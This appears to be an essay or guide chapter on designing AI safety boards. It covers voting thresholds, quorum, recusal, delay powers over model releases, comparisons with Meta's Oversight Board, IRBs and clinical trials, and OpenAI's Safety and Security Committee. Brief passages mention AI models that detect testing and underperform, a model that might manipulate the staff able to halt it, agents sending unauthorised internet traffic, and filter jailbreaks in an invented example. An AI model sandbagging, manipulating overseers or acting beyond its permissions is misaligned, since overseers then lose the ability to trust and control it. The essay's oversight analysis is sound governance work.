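When members abstain, the wording of a threshold can decide the outcome. Suppose all seven members of a board attend a vote on a proposal to advise against a release, and three vote for it, two vote against it and two abstain. The proposal passes if it needs a majority of the votes cast, but fails if it needs a majority of the members present, because three is less than half of seven.

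Schuett and colleagues expect most boards to give each member one vote, but they mention quadratic voting as an alternative. In one version, each member has a fixed number of points and uses one point to cast one vote, four to cast two and nine to cast three. This lets members put more weight on the decisions they care about most. On a safety board, though, the company could submit a series of minor questions so that members had few points left for an important one, a problem that equal votes avoid.

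### How quorum changes the number of votes needed

On a board of seven, the number of votes needed to pass a proposal depends on who attends:

| Members present | Majority of those present | Two-thirds of those present | Majority of all seven |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

If a seven-member board decides by a majority of those present, a quorum of four allows three members to decide for the whole board. Raising the quorum to five means that three absentees can block every decision, even if the other four members agree.

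A quorum can also give members a reason to leave before a vote. If the quorum is four and three of the four members present support a proposal, it passes 3–1 when the opponent stays but fails for lack of a quorum when the opponent walks out. Requiring four votes for a proposal, however many members attend, removes this incentive because leaving has the same effect as voting against. It also stops a company from getting a decision from three members by choosing a date when the others are away.

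### How many votes should hold a release

Requiring more votes to hold a release reduces false alarms but lets dangerous models through more often. To estimate the size of this tradeoff, suppose each of the seven members has a 70% chance of spotting a real danger and a 20% chance of raising a false alarm about a safe model. Suppose also that every member attends, judges independently and votes to hold the release if they see a danger.

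There are 35 ways to choose three members out of seven. The chance that exactly three spot a real danger is therefore 35 × 0.7³ × 0.3⁴, or 9.7%. Adding the chances of exactly three through seven votes gives a 97.1% chance of at least three. The same method with 0.2 in place of 0.7 gives the chance of a false alarm.

| Votes needed to hold | Dangerous releases caught | Safe releases wrongly held |
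|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 99.6% | 42.3% |
| 3 | 97.1% | 14.8% |
| 4 | 87.4% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 64.7% | 0.5% |

A board that decides by ordinary majority misses about one danger in eight. If it requires a two-thirds majority, which takes five votes, it misses more than a third of them, even though the higher threshold sounds more careful.

The best threshold for holding a release depends on how common dangerous models are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If one release in ten is dangerous, lowering the threshold from four votes to three catches about one more dangerous model in every 100 releases and wrongly holds about ten more safe ones. This is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model is at least 11 times as bad as holding a safe one. Lowering the threshold to two is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous model is about 100 times as bad.

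A ratio of 100 is plausible for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, especially if the hold lasts only a few days. But a board that stopped two in five safe releases for weeks would soon lose the company's cooperation, which this calculation leaves out. Requiring three votes is a reasonable compromise for a hold of moderate length.

The 70% and 20% figures are illustrative, since nobody knows how well board members spot dangerous models. If each member spotted only half of them, a threshold of three would catch 77.3% and a threshold of four would catch 50%. A low threshold therefore helps more when members miss more dangerous models, provided they do not also raise more false alarms.

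### Why shared briefings make a board less reliable

The calculation assumes that one member's mistake does not make another's more likely. But members often read the same briefing, written by the company's staff. If it omits a worrying test result, they may all miss the danger.

In the extreme case, all seven members rely entirely on the briefing and always agree. The board then performs no better than one member, catching 70% of dangers and wrongly holding 20% of safe releases, whatever the voting threshold.

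In a milder and more realistic case, the briefing omits the crucial evidence for one dangerous model in five. Each member then has only a 20% chance of objecting to that model, the same as for a safe one. When the briefing is complete, each member spots the danger 82.5% of the time, so each member's average across all dangerous models is still 70%. With a threshold of three, the board catches about 83% of dangerous models instead of 97%, which means it misses about six times as many.

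More members would not solve this problem, because they would read the same briefing, but better sources might. Schuett and colleagues note that a company may, intentionally or not, withhold or misrepresent information, deliver it late, or bury important facts in long documents. They recommend that boards combine several sources and cross-check important information. They expect internal auditors and outside assessors to be the most objective, while managers' reports may be too positive and whistleblowers' too negative.

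A board could ask two members to read the original test results and another two to interview the testers before anyone sees the company's summary. Members could also write down provisional votes before the discussion, so that a confident speaker does not sway everyone. They should still discuss the evidence before the final vote, since one member may have noticed something the others missed. These steps require little effort, but no one has tested whether they would make an AI board's members more independent.

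### What happens when the board does not decide

Whether a board requires votes to block a release or votes to approve one matters even when there is no tie. On a board of seven, "four votes to hold" and "four votes to approve" give the same result if everyone votes, but the results can differ when members are absent.

If two of the seven are absent and the chances for each member are the same as before, the results are:

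| Rule | Dangerous releases caught | Safe releases wrongly held |
|---|---:|---:|
| The release goes ahead unless four members vote to hold it | 52.8% | 0.7% |
| The release waits until four members vote to approve it | 96.9% | 26.3% |

Under the first rule, each absence helps the company, which may have little reason to fill an empty seat or find a date that suits everyone. The second rule gives the company a strong reason to do both. But it also lets members delay a release by staying away, so a board that uses this rule should have alternates who can replace absent members.

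The way Meta's Oversight Board approves draft decisions seems to have changed. In *Oversight Board for Content Decisions* (2020), a transcript of a call with reporters, Facebook explained that a small panel's draft would become final once a majority of the full board approved it. Under the bylaws of June 2025, a majority can instead vote to send a draft back for another review. The bylaws do not clearly state what happens if the full board splits evenly, but the draft presumably stands, whereas a tie would have blocked it under the 2020 procedure.

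### How Meta's Oversight Board decides a case

The Oversight Board handles an ordinary case in five steps:

1. A committee of members selects the case. It tries to reach consensus, but a simple majority is enough, according to the Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Reviews and Policy Guidance* (2024). A majority of the full board can overrule the committee.
2. The staff assign the case to five members, at random where possible. At least one must come from the region that the content mainly affects.
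3. The panel meets in private. All five members must take part and vote, and nobody may abstain. If one cannot attend, the panel waits or someone else takes that seat.
4. The panel drafts a decision with reasons, including any dissenting views.
5. The full board comments on the draft and can send the case to a new panel by majority vote.

The board aims to finish within 90 days of announcing the case. A panel has five votes and allows no abstentions, so it cannot tie on whether to uphold or overturn Meta's decision. Three people can therefore make a ruling that binds Meta, although the other members have a chance to correct it.

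The full board uses looser rules for its other business. A quorum is a majority of all members, and decisions need a majority of those present. Members may abstain but not vote by proxy. On a board of 20, 11 members are a quorum and six votes can be enough to pass a decision.

Small panels suit Meta's board partly because it can usually reverse a mistake. Some mistakes by a frontier developer's board would be permanent, so all of its members should vote on each major release. The developer's board should still copy the Meta board's rule that everyone assigned to a case must vote.

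The amendment rules are a worse model. Two-thirds of the members can change the article that governs the board's own work if the managers of its service company consent. But Meta must also consent to changes to the part on case procedure, and to changes to the conflict-of-interest rules. A founder should not copy either requirement for Meta's consent.

### Research ethics boards and Delaware committees

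US research ethics boards, called institutional review boards (IRBs), have a stricter default. The federal rules in eCFR's *IRB functions and operations* require more than half of the members to be present, including at least one whose main concerns are not scientific. A majority of those present must approve the research, so a tie or enough abstentions can stop it. The institution's officials may reject a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one without the board's approval.

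These rules come from the Food and Drug Administration. UC San Diego's training presentation *Quorum* (2025) notes that the Department of Health and Human Services uses the same rules for quorum.

An AI safety board could adapt the requirement for a nonscientist by including in its quorum at least one person who can interpret the test results and one whose expertise lies outside AI. The University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences' *IRB Policy 3.2 Quorum* (2025) goes further. For some kinds of research participants, the board postpones an item if nobody present has the right background to review it. This protects participants because the research cannot begin in the meantime. If an AI company could release a model while the board waited for an expert, the same rule would benefit the company instead.

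Delaware's *General Corporation Law* sets the default rules for a committee of a company's directors. A quorum is more than half of the committee's current members, and a majority of those present decides. A committee of three can therefore meet with two directors, but if only two attend, both must agree to make a decision.

The company can change these numbers in ways that weaken a safety committee. It can lower the quorum to one-third, which would let a single director act for a committee of three. The full board can also pass a resolution to raise the quorum or the number of votes needed, unless the charter or bylaws prevent it. So directors who disliked a safety committee could require unanimity and leave it unable to act. Fixing the numbers in the charter is safer, because a majority of directors cannot change the charter on its own.

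The main differences are:

| Rule | Panel of Meta's Oversight Board | US research ethics board | Delaware committee of directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quorum | All five members | More than half, including a nonscientist | More than half, unless the company changes it |
| Votes needed | Three of five | More than half of those present | More than half of those present, unless the company requires more |
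| Effect of an abstention | Not allowed | Counts against approval | Counts against the proposal |
| If a vote is tied | Cannot happen on a yes-or-no question | The research may not begin | The proposal fails |
| Acting without a meeting | The panel must deliberate together | Only for minor changes and some low-risk research | Only if every member agrees in writing |

Delaware's last rule helps dissenters because any director who refuses to sign can force the committee to meet and hear the objection. The committee can meet remotely, but all participants must be able to hear each other, so a string of emails is not enough.

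### Recusal and ties

A member of Meta's board must withdraw from a case if the member, the board's director or the co-chairs identify a conflict of interest that requires it. If the director decides that a conflict is too minor to require withdrawal, the staff record it.

A safety board's rules need to specify whether recused members still count towards the quorum. At the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, recused members can be excluded from the quorum, and if too few members remain, the board cannot vote again until enough return. Under Delaware law, directors with a personal interest in a transaction can count towards the quorum.

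The Arkansas rule makes sense where research cannot start without the board's approval. It would be dangerous on an AI board if releases go ahead unless the board objects, because a company could offer research grants to several members' laboratories and create enough conflicts of interest to prevent a vote. Such a board should count recused members towards the quorum but give them no vote.

Recusal also makes any fixed threshold harder to reach. If four votes are needed to hold a release and two of seven members withdraw, four of the remaining five must agree. Alternates are the best remedy, and Delaware law allows them on committees of directors. A safety board could appoint two, who would read the same papers as the full members. The other members should decide whether a disputed conflict of interest is serious, since the company may want a critic to withdraw.

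One recusal on a board of seven also leaves six voters, who can tie. Some boards give the chair a casting vote, and Anthropic's earlier charter gave one to its chief executive. For a Delaware board of directors, a casting vote would belong in the charter, where the law lets a company give some directors more votes than others. An ethics or safety board is better off without a casting vote, because a company that influenced the choice of chair would have an advantage whenever the board was evenly divided. If three votes are enough to hold a release, a 3–3 vote holds it and no casting vote is needed.

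### Recording dissent

The directors should see the number of votes on each side and the minority's reasons, as well as the board's decision. A statement such as "The board supports the release" could, on its own, mean that all seven members were confident or that three of them expected a disaster.

Meta's board publishes dissenting views in its decisions but does not name the dissenters. Members agree to keep deliberations confidential and to speak about a decision only through the joint statement. These rules let them change their minds without embarrassment, but outsiders cannot tell whether the same member has raised the same objection for years.

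For an AI board, the directors could receive a dissent with names, and the public could receive a version without names or dangerous technical details. The majority should not be able to edit or delay the dissent. The minority could have two days to write it, so that it reaches the directors before they act.

A company can use a dissent as an excuse to ignore the majority, and members may start writing for the public instead of trying to persuade each other. Axon's board voted 8–4 against the company's drone pilot, and the four votes in favour gave the company some support for its position. Even so, directors can ask better questions when they know that members disagreed.

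A written record would also help the board find out how well its members judge risk. Before each vote, members could record their estimates of the probability that the release would cause a particular harm within a year. The board could later compare these estimates with what happened and replace the 70% and 20% in the calculation above with real figures. This would take many years, because serious harms are rare and nobody learns what harm an unreleased model would have caused.

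### Emergency meetings

Schuett and colleagues point out that a board cannot respond properly to an emergency if it can meet only when the company asks. At Meta's board, the lead co-chair or a majority of members can call a special meeting. In-person meetings need eight weeks' notice and remote ones two days, except in an imminent emergency. Requiring a majority is too strict for a safety board, because a few worried members may need the meeting to persuade the others.

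Meta's board also has an expedited procedure for posts that could cause urgent harm, in which a panel decides within 30 days without a vote of the full board. Expedited decisions bind Meta as ordinary ones do, according to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. Under earlier rules, which Lawfare described, the board had to accept every urgent case Meta sent. The co-chairs can now refuse these cases, but they still need Meta's consent to expedite a case that Meta did not refer as urgent. Meta decides what happens to the post until the board rules.

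An AI developer's board should be able to act quickly without the company's permission. Thirty days would also be too slow if the company were about to release a model to millions of people.

Under HHS's *Use of Expedited Review Procedures* (2003), the chair or an experienced member of a research ethics board can act alone to approve a study that qualifies for fast review, but not to reject it. The federal rules limit fast review to minor changes and listed kinds of minimal-risk research, and require the board to tell its other members about each approval. The board can reject a study only through its full review procedure, and must give the researcher written reasons and a chance to respond.

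This saves time on harmless studies, while research without approval stays on hold. If a model will be released unless the safety board objects, the board needs the opposite rule, under which a few members can impose a brief hold but only the full board can clear the model. It should copy the duty to inform the other members and give the company written reasons.

### Recommended thresholds

A single voting threshold for all decisions would be either too low for permanent ones or too high for emergencies. The table lists suggested rules for a board of seven. "Precedent" means that an existing body uses a similar rule, not that anyone has shown it works. The calculations depend on the assumed figures of 70% and 20%.

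| Decision | Votes needed | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call an emergency meeting or request test results | Any two members | The minority may need evidence to persuade the others | Argument alone |
| Hold a release until the emergency meeting | Any two members | A false alarm costs only a few days | Calculation, plus the argument that short delays are cheap |
| Hold a release while the board gathers evidence | Three of all seven | This catches many more dangers than a majority rule would | Calculation |
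| Extend the hold or give final advice against a release | Four of all seven | A long delay needs broader support | Argument alone |
| Approve a model that has reached a danger threshold in the company's safety framework | Five of all seven | Three doubters can block it, and absences do not help the company | Calculation, with precedent for requiring approval |
| Ordinary business | Majority of those present, with a quorum of four | Mistakes are easy to correct | Precedent |
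| Change the board's rules | Five of all seven | A narrow majority should not be able to weaken the minority's rights | Precedent |

Raising the threshold from three votes to four makes sense only if the members learn something between the two votes. Without new evidence, three worried members would delay the release for a few weeks and then lose the vote. When the board imposes the first hold, it should therefore decide which tests or answers it needs.

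A company may object that these rules let a minority interfere with its main business. This is a fair objection to a long hold, so extending one needs four votes. For the shorter hold, the board could require that at least one of the three votes come from a technical expert. This would prevent some uninformed objections, but it would also give the company a reason to favour lenient experts when the board is first set up. The scope and length of each hold belong in a separate delay clause.

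A founder could put the remaining rules into the board's bylaws like this:

> Four members are a quorum. Members who withdraw because of a conflict of interest count towards the quorum but may not vote. If a conflict is disputed, the other members decide whether the member must withdraw. An alternate votes in place of any member who is absent or has withdrawn. Before the Board discusses a release, each member gives the secretary a provisional vote with reasons. Members may abstain from the final vote only because of a conflict of interest. The chair has one vote and no casting vote. Before the directors act on the Board's decision, the Board must send them the number of votes on each side and the full text of any dissent.

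## Writing a power to delay a release

Voting rules matter only if a vote to hold a release has some effect. Under the sample mandate for an advisory board, the company must wait for the board's advice but may then ignore it. A board with delay authority can make the company hold back a model until someone has addressed the board's concerns. The clause granting this power must specify which events trigger a review, what evidence the company must provide, what justifies a hold, how long a hold lasts and who can override it.

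### A recommendation, a hold or an approval

Delay authority comes in different strengths, and a board that can only recommend a delay does not really have it:

| Power | If the board does nothing | If the board objects | Who gains from stalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | The release goes ahead | The company gives reasons and may go ahead | Nobody, since the company can proceed anyway |
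| Time-limited hold | The release goes ahead after the notice period | The company waits until the board lifts the hold or lets it lapse | The company, which can wait for the hold to lapse |
| Approval | The model stays unreleased | The model stays unreleased | Board members who would rather not decide |

The strictest proposals require approval before a developer can proceed. *Certified Safe* (2024) would let a company deploy a frontier model only after a reviewing body had approved it and set conditions for its use. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) would require a supermajority of the national project's board to approve each major stage of a model's development. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that regulators could eventually decide whether to authorise high-risk models, and could ask for more tests,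 further training or stronger safeguards. A company's safety board also needs the power to ask for these measures, because it might otherwise approve a doubtful model when refusal seems too drastic.

These three proposals rely on government power. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) instead start with a contract. An independent team inside each developer would have the same access as employees, money from a pooled fund, and the power to stop any action on a short, published list. They expect this power will need legislation to last. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions in this way, so they have a stake in the idea.

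A founder can use all three strengths for different releases. A recommendation is enough for a routine update, and a time-limited hold suits most new models. A model that has reached a danger threshold in the company's safety framework should need the board's approval.

### Which events trigger a review

The triggers have to cover internal use as well as release, because employees often have more control over a model than customers do. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that employees can change a model's instructions, connect it to other tools and let AI systems direct one another with little supervision.

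Hastings-Woodhouse proposes four checkpoints:

- before the main training run begins
- after that run, before the further training that adds specific skills and safety features
- before employees use the model
- whenever the model gains access to more systems, data or computing power

Rosenbacke and colleagues list fewer triggers: large training runs, releases of highly capable models, and the use of AI agents outside an isolated test environment. The trigger for agents is useful because a company can make an old model much more dangerous by giving it new permissions.

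A rule about "large" training runs should define "large" with a number. Developers' safety frameworks measure growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's framework in 2025 called for new safety tests at every twofold increase, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grew 64-fold, these rules would trigger six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind. A fourfold increase is a reasonable starting point for a board that meets only a few times a year.

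Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly between these points, so Hastings-Woodhouse would also require a report whenever a model shows an ability on a fixed list. The threshold for reporting should be well below the one for stopping, so the board has time to act.

### The Deployment Safety Board

The joint Deployment Safety Board of Microsoft and OpenAI shows why it matters who decides whether a trigger applies. *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* (2023) explains that the two companies established the board's processes in 2021. A model that crossed an agreed capability threshold needed a review before its first release. Staff documented in detail how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, including the results of attempts to make the model misbehave. The board reviewed several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft then separately reviewed each product that used a model.

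This design, with its written trigger and evidence, was advanced for 2021, but Microsoft did not always follow it. In 2022 it tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the safety board had approved the model. Microsoft at first denied this and later admitted it, according to a letter to Sam Altman from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan. Madhyamam, summarising an investigation by The New Yorker, reported that OpenAI had advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting.

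Two other accounts concern OpenAI's executives. In late 2022, Altman allegedly told the directors that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reports that Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the documents and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features. Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, describes sworn testimony by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the company's internal safety board. She also testified that she did not believe he was telling the truth.

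The accounts of 2022 and Murati's testimony come partly from people who had fallen out with Altman, but the evidence for the India test does not depend on them. All of them point to the same gaps in the rules. To close these gaps, the board's secretary should keep a list of models in development and decide which ones need review. An exemption should count only if the board has signed it. Engineers should need a signed release document before they can deploy a model, and any partner company with a copy of the model should have to accept the same rule.

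### What evidence the company owes

Several proposals would have the company submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) considers safety cases mainly for deployment decisions, though they could also inform decisions during development. With a safety case, the company has to show that the model is safe, instead of the board having to show that it is dangerous.

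Nuclear regulation gives this burden a number. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a US requirement that reactor designs keep the expected frequency of a large meltdown below one in 10,000 years. Nobody can make such a calculation for a frontier model. She acknowledges that a complete safety case may be impossible for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that a project that insisted on one would probably have to pause. A private company is unlikely to agree to that for every release. Its clause could instead list the minimum contents of a file:

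- all safety test results, including failed and repeated attempts
- the planned users and permissions, and the safeguards for each
- incidents and open questions left over from the previous model
- a plan for restricting or withdrawing the model if something goes wrong
- any written disagreement from the people who ran the tests

The third item addresses what Rosenbacke and colleagues call "review debt", which builds up when a company starts a new model before anyone has understood the problems of the last one. They propose that each developer publish how long it took to build a model and how long independent reviewers took to check it. They do not treat either number as a measure of safety, because a long review can still be poor. But if building gets faster while checking does not, the board will know that it needs more reviewers or more time.

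The notice period should begin only when the file is complete. Otherwise a company could submit a summary on the first day and the important results just before the period ends.

### What justifies a hold and what ends it

A board can base a delay on a measured limit or on its own judgment. A limit is easier to apply and harder to dispute afterward. Tech Policy Press argues in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that limits on intolerable risk are one of the few mechanisms that might lead a company to refuse a release. But limits cover only the dangers that someone anticipated, so the board should also be able to delay a release when the file doesn't address a serious risk, provided it states the concern in writing and names the evidence that would settle it.

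A hold can end on a date or when the company meets a condition. OpenAI uses a condition, since its committee of directors can delay a release "until safety concerns are addressed". If the hold has only an end date, the company can wait without fixing anything, but a hold with only a condition may never end, especially if the board keeps adding demands. A better clause combines the two, so that the hold ends when the company supplies the required evidence or after 30 days, whichever comes first, unless the board renews it.

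The delay must be renewable in practice, because 30 days may be too short to understand a new kind of failure. In May 2026, OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised internet traffic from AI agents under test. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the engineers did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July, even though they had full access to the company's systems.

Some dangers need a response before a board can meet. In Hastings-Woodhouse's national project, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by contacting one designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever asked for the halt would justify it in writing within about an hour, and the board would hear of any credible threat within several more hours. An employee could abuse this power to sabotage the project,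 but only briefly, since longer halts would need approval from more senior people.

### What clinical trials offer as a model

Data monitoring committees in clinical trials are the closest developed model for a safety board with a say in whether to stop a release. Their members are mostly doctors and statisticians independent of the trial's sponsor, usually a drug company. They examine the results while the trial is running and advise the sponsor whether to continue, change or stop it. The sponsor can legally reject the advice, but regulators and research ethics boards can halt the trial themselves.

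In December 2006, the committee for a trial of Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib in about 15,000 patients found that 82 of those taking the drug had died, compared with 51 in the other group. Pfizer stopped the trial almost immediately and abandoned the drug, on which it had reportedly spent about $800 million. So a committee's advice can be enough, even when a lot of money is at stake, if the evidence is clear and rejecting the advice would have consequences.

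These committees also get their evidence directly. A separate statistician usually sends them the results for each group, while the sponsor's managers do not know which patients are taking the drug. OpenAI's directors were in a much weaker position. Toner has alleged that Altman gave them inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes (Fortune, 2024). An AI company could give its safety board direct access to evidence by having its testers send their results to the board and to management at the same time.

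Researchers fix a trial's stopping rules before it begins. If they apply the usual 5% significance test at each of five reviews, a drug with no effect has about a 14% chance of appearing to have one at least once. A common method, the O'Brien–Fleming rule, therefore requires stronger evidence at earlier reviews. With five reviews, the difference between the groups must be at least about 4.6 standard errors (a measure of chance variation) at the first review and about 2.0 at the last. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends setting stopping rules in advance for experiments on AI too, because they keep researchers from stopping too early or continuing despite known problems.

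An AI developer may be tempted to repeat a safety test until the model passes. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing on each attempt. If the company makes five independent attempts and reports only the best, it has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of reporting a pass. The clause that gives the board power to delay a release should fix the number of attempts in advance and require the company to report them all.

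The analogy has limits. A trial compares patients who take a drug with similar patients who do not, so the committee can tell whether the drug caused the extra deaths. A safety board usually has to predict harm from laboratory tests, without such a comparison. The model may also detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability. The people a model harms may never have heard of it, whereas patients in a trial have agreed to take part and can leave.

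A different part of drug regulation is a better guide for the hold itself. In the United States, a company can generally begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it files its plans, unless the Food and Drug Administration imposes a "clinical hold". The agency must explain its concerns. Once the company has answered all of them, the agency must reply within 30 days, but the hold remains until the agency lifts it.

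### Who can override a hold

A hold that the chief executive can override is only a recommendation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that chief executives at most of the 12 developers it examined still had substantial discretion over whether to go ahead.

It is better to give the board of directors the power to override a delay. Under Delaware law, this may also make the clause easier to defend, because the directors keep the final decision on the company's main business. But an override should place some burden on them. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose recording and publishing every override, with the reasons and the name of the person responsible. A founder could also require a supermajority vote and a one-week waiting period, which would give the safety board time to go to court if the directors had broken the rules.

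The safety board should also have to explain decisions not to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention Switzerland's financial regulator, which had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never used the strongest one before the bank collapsed in 2023. If a board never delays a release, the company may be careful, or the board may be afraid of conflict with it. Outsiders could tell which only if the board recorded its reasons.

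A founder could add the following to the sample mandate, whose second clause lists the releases, internal uses and changes that need review:

> 7. The Company shall give the Board a complete file of evidence at least 30 days before any of these steps, or before a training run with more than four times the effective compute of any earlier run.
> 8. The Board may hold the step for up to 30 days if a result crosses a limit in the Company's safety framework or the file leaves a serious risk unanswered. The Board shall state its concern and the evidence that would end the hold.
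> 9. The hold ends when the Board accepts that evidence or when the 30 days run out. The Board may renew it twice. Each day the Company is late for a deadline adds one day to the hold.
> 10. Only the board of directors may override a hold, by a two-thirds vote after hearing the Board. At least seven days before going ahead, the Company shall publish the decision, the reasons and the names of the directors who supported it.
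> 11. The Company may restrict or switch off a model at any time. The exception for urgent security fixes in clause 2 also applies to clause 7, but only if the fix adds no capabilities. The Company shall submit the fix for review within 14 days.

A model that needs approval would stay unreleased after the last renewal.

### A 30-day hold from start to finish

The following example uses invented results and the voting thresholds suggested earlier for a board of seven:

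| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | The company submits its file and plans to release the model on March 31 |
| March 4 | The board's secretary confirms that the file was complete on March 1 |
| March 17 | Three members vote for a hold, because testers writing in languages other than English got past the filter on biological weapons in 9% of attempts |
| March 18 | The board sends its reasons and asks for a new test by outsiders, with a success rate for attackers of 1% or less |
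| April 7 | The company submits an improved filter and the outsiders begin testing |
| April 12 | The testers send their results to the board and the company |
| April 14 | The board votes on whether to lift or renew the hold |
| April 16 | The hold lapses at midnight unless the board has renewed it |

If attackers now succeed in 0.6% of attempts, the board lifts the hold on April 14 and the company releases the model the next day, 15 days later than planned. If they still succeed in 4%, four members can renew the hold until May 16. Without a further renewal, the company could release the model 47 days late, on May 17.

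The board might also split, with only three members voting to renew. The hold would then lapse, and the company could release the model on April 17 with a filter that had failed the board's test. This is the main weakness of a time-limited hold. If the model had reached a danger threshold, it would stay unreleased because approval would require five votes.

### Objections to delay authority

Companies will object to the delay. Caputo, who supports independent safety teams, concedes that any friction takes resources away from delivering AI's benefits. Early review shortens the delay. In the example, the board voted two weeks before the planned launch, so nearly half of the 30-day hold had passed by the launch date. The hold therefore delayed the launch by 15 days, about a seventh of the 110 days that, by one estimate, usually separate major models.

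A hold can also allow limited access to the model. Business Today's *OpenAI's next flagship AI model faces launch delay* (2026) reports that the White House asked for safety checks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June 2026, and that Altman told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview period. A safety board could similarly give access to a few customers whose use it can monitor. It should limit their number because a preview open to millions of people amounts to a release.

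A harder objection to answer is that a company that waits may lose customers to a rival that does not, and the public may be no safer. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that binding stops take effect only once a set number of developers have signed up. This removes the disadvantage of going first, but it could postpone the power indefinitely, and competitors would need antitrust advice on such an agreement. A single company could start with short holds and with triggers that apply to internal use, where a delay does not immediately lose it customers. Directors who think a rival's release justifies an override can publish that as their reason.

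A hold on an urgent security fix could leave customers exposed to an attack, so the sample mandate exempts such fixes. Because a company might put new features into a "fix" to avoid review, the exemption in clause 11 doesn't cover anything that adds capabilities, and the clause requires a review afterwards. It also lets the company switch off a model without asking the board, since a delay clause should never keep a dangerous model running.

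Late briefings could make the power to delay a release useless. Toner has said that OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022 without warning its board of directors. The sample mandate helps by requiring consultation before any public announcement. Sharing test results with the board early would also leave fewer surprises in the final file. If the file arrives late, the launch should be delayed by the same number of days, without needing a board vote.

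## How OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee holds the power to delay

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the most developed example of a committee at a frontier developer with the power to delay releases. Its chair has testified that it caused several delays, and OpenAI has promised two state attorneys general that the committee will keep the power to halt a release. But OpenAI has not published the documents that define this power, so outsiders can check only parts of it.

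### From an announcement to an agreement

The committee originally included Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, so he helped oversee his own decisions. OpenAI listed him and Bret Taylor, the board's chair, as members when Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined in 2024. After a 90-day review, the committee recommended a more independent structure.

OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced the new version of the committee on September 16, with Kolter as chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and it could delay a release "along with the full board". This wording left unclear whether the four members could delay a model if the other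 directors disagreed. The power also came from a resolution the directors had passed a day earlier and could presumably have reversed.

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 gave the committee a firmer basis. OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, controlled by the original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. California and Delaware supervise the nonprofit's charitable assets, so their attorneys general could have opposed the plan. California investigated for about a year and a half, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Both states agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI.

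### The terms

The agreement published by the California Attorney General (2025) contains five terms that matter for a delay:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, not the company.
- A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
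- On safety and security, the company's directors and the committee's members may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. He can attend all its meetings as an observer and receives the information its directors receive.

Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly the same commitments but does not mention the contract.

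The agreement leaves unclear whether a release needs the committee's consent or goes ahead unless the committee objects. It says the approval right should match "current practice" but does not describe that practice.

The committee can halt a release that the thresholds permit, so it can use its own judgment where the written limits miss a danger. OpenAI needed this kind of judgment in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. But the framework did not yet specify safeguards for models at that level.

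The mission-only rule goes further than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors because it keeps profit out of the decision. If delaying a model for a month would cost OpenAI $1 billion, its directors may not count that loss as a reason to release the model. They could still argue that the money would pay for research that serves the mission, or that people would benefit from having the model sooner. Unless someone wrote down the real reason, an outsider would struggle to prove that the directors had acted for profit.

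The scope of these rules is also unclear. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, pointed out in November 2025 that "safety and security issues" includes everything the committee's members decide in that role. This definition establishes which standard the members must apply, but not which matters the company must bring to them. A new model clearly qualifies, but a military contract or a change to a training method might not.

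### Who can enforce the terms

California can take a dispute over the agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. This improves on the 2024 announcement, which OpenAI could have withdrawn on its own.

The nonprofit could also sue the company for breaking the contract that contains the approval right. But the committee would probably need the nonprofit's board to bring the case, and nine of that board's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company they would be suing. The nonprofit can also remove the company's directors, but those nine would then be voting on their own seats.

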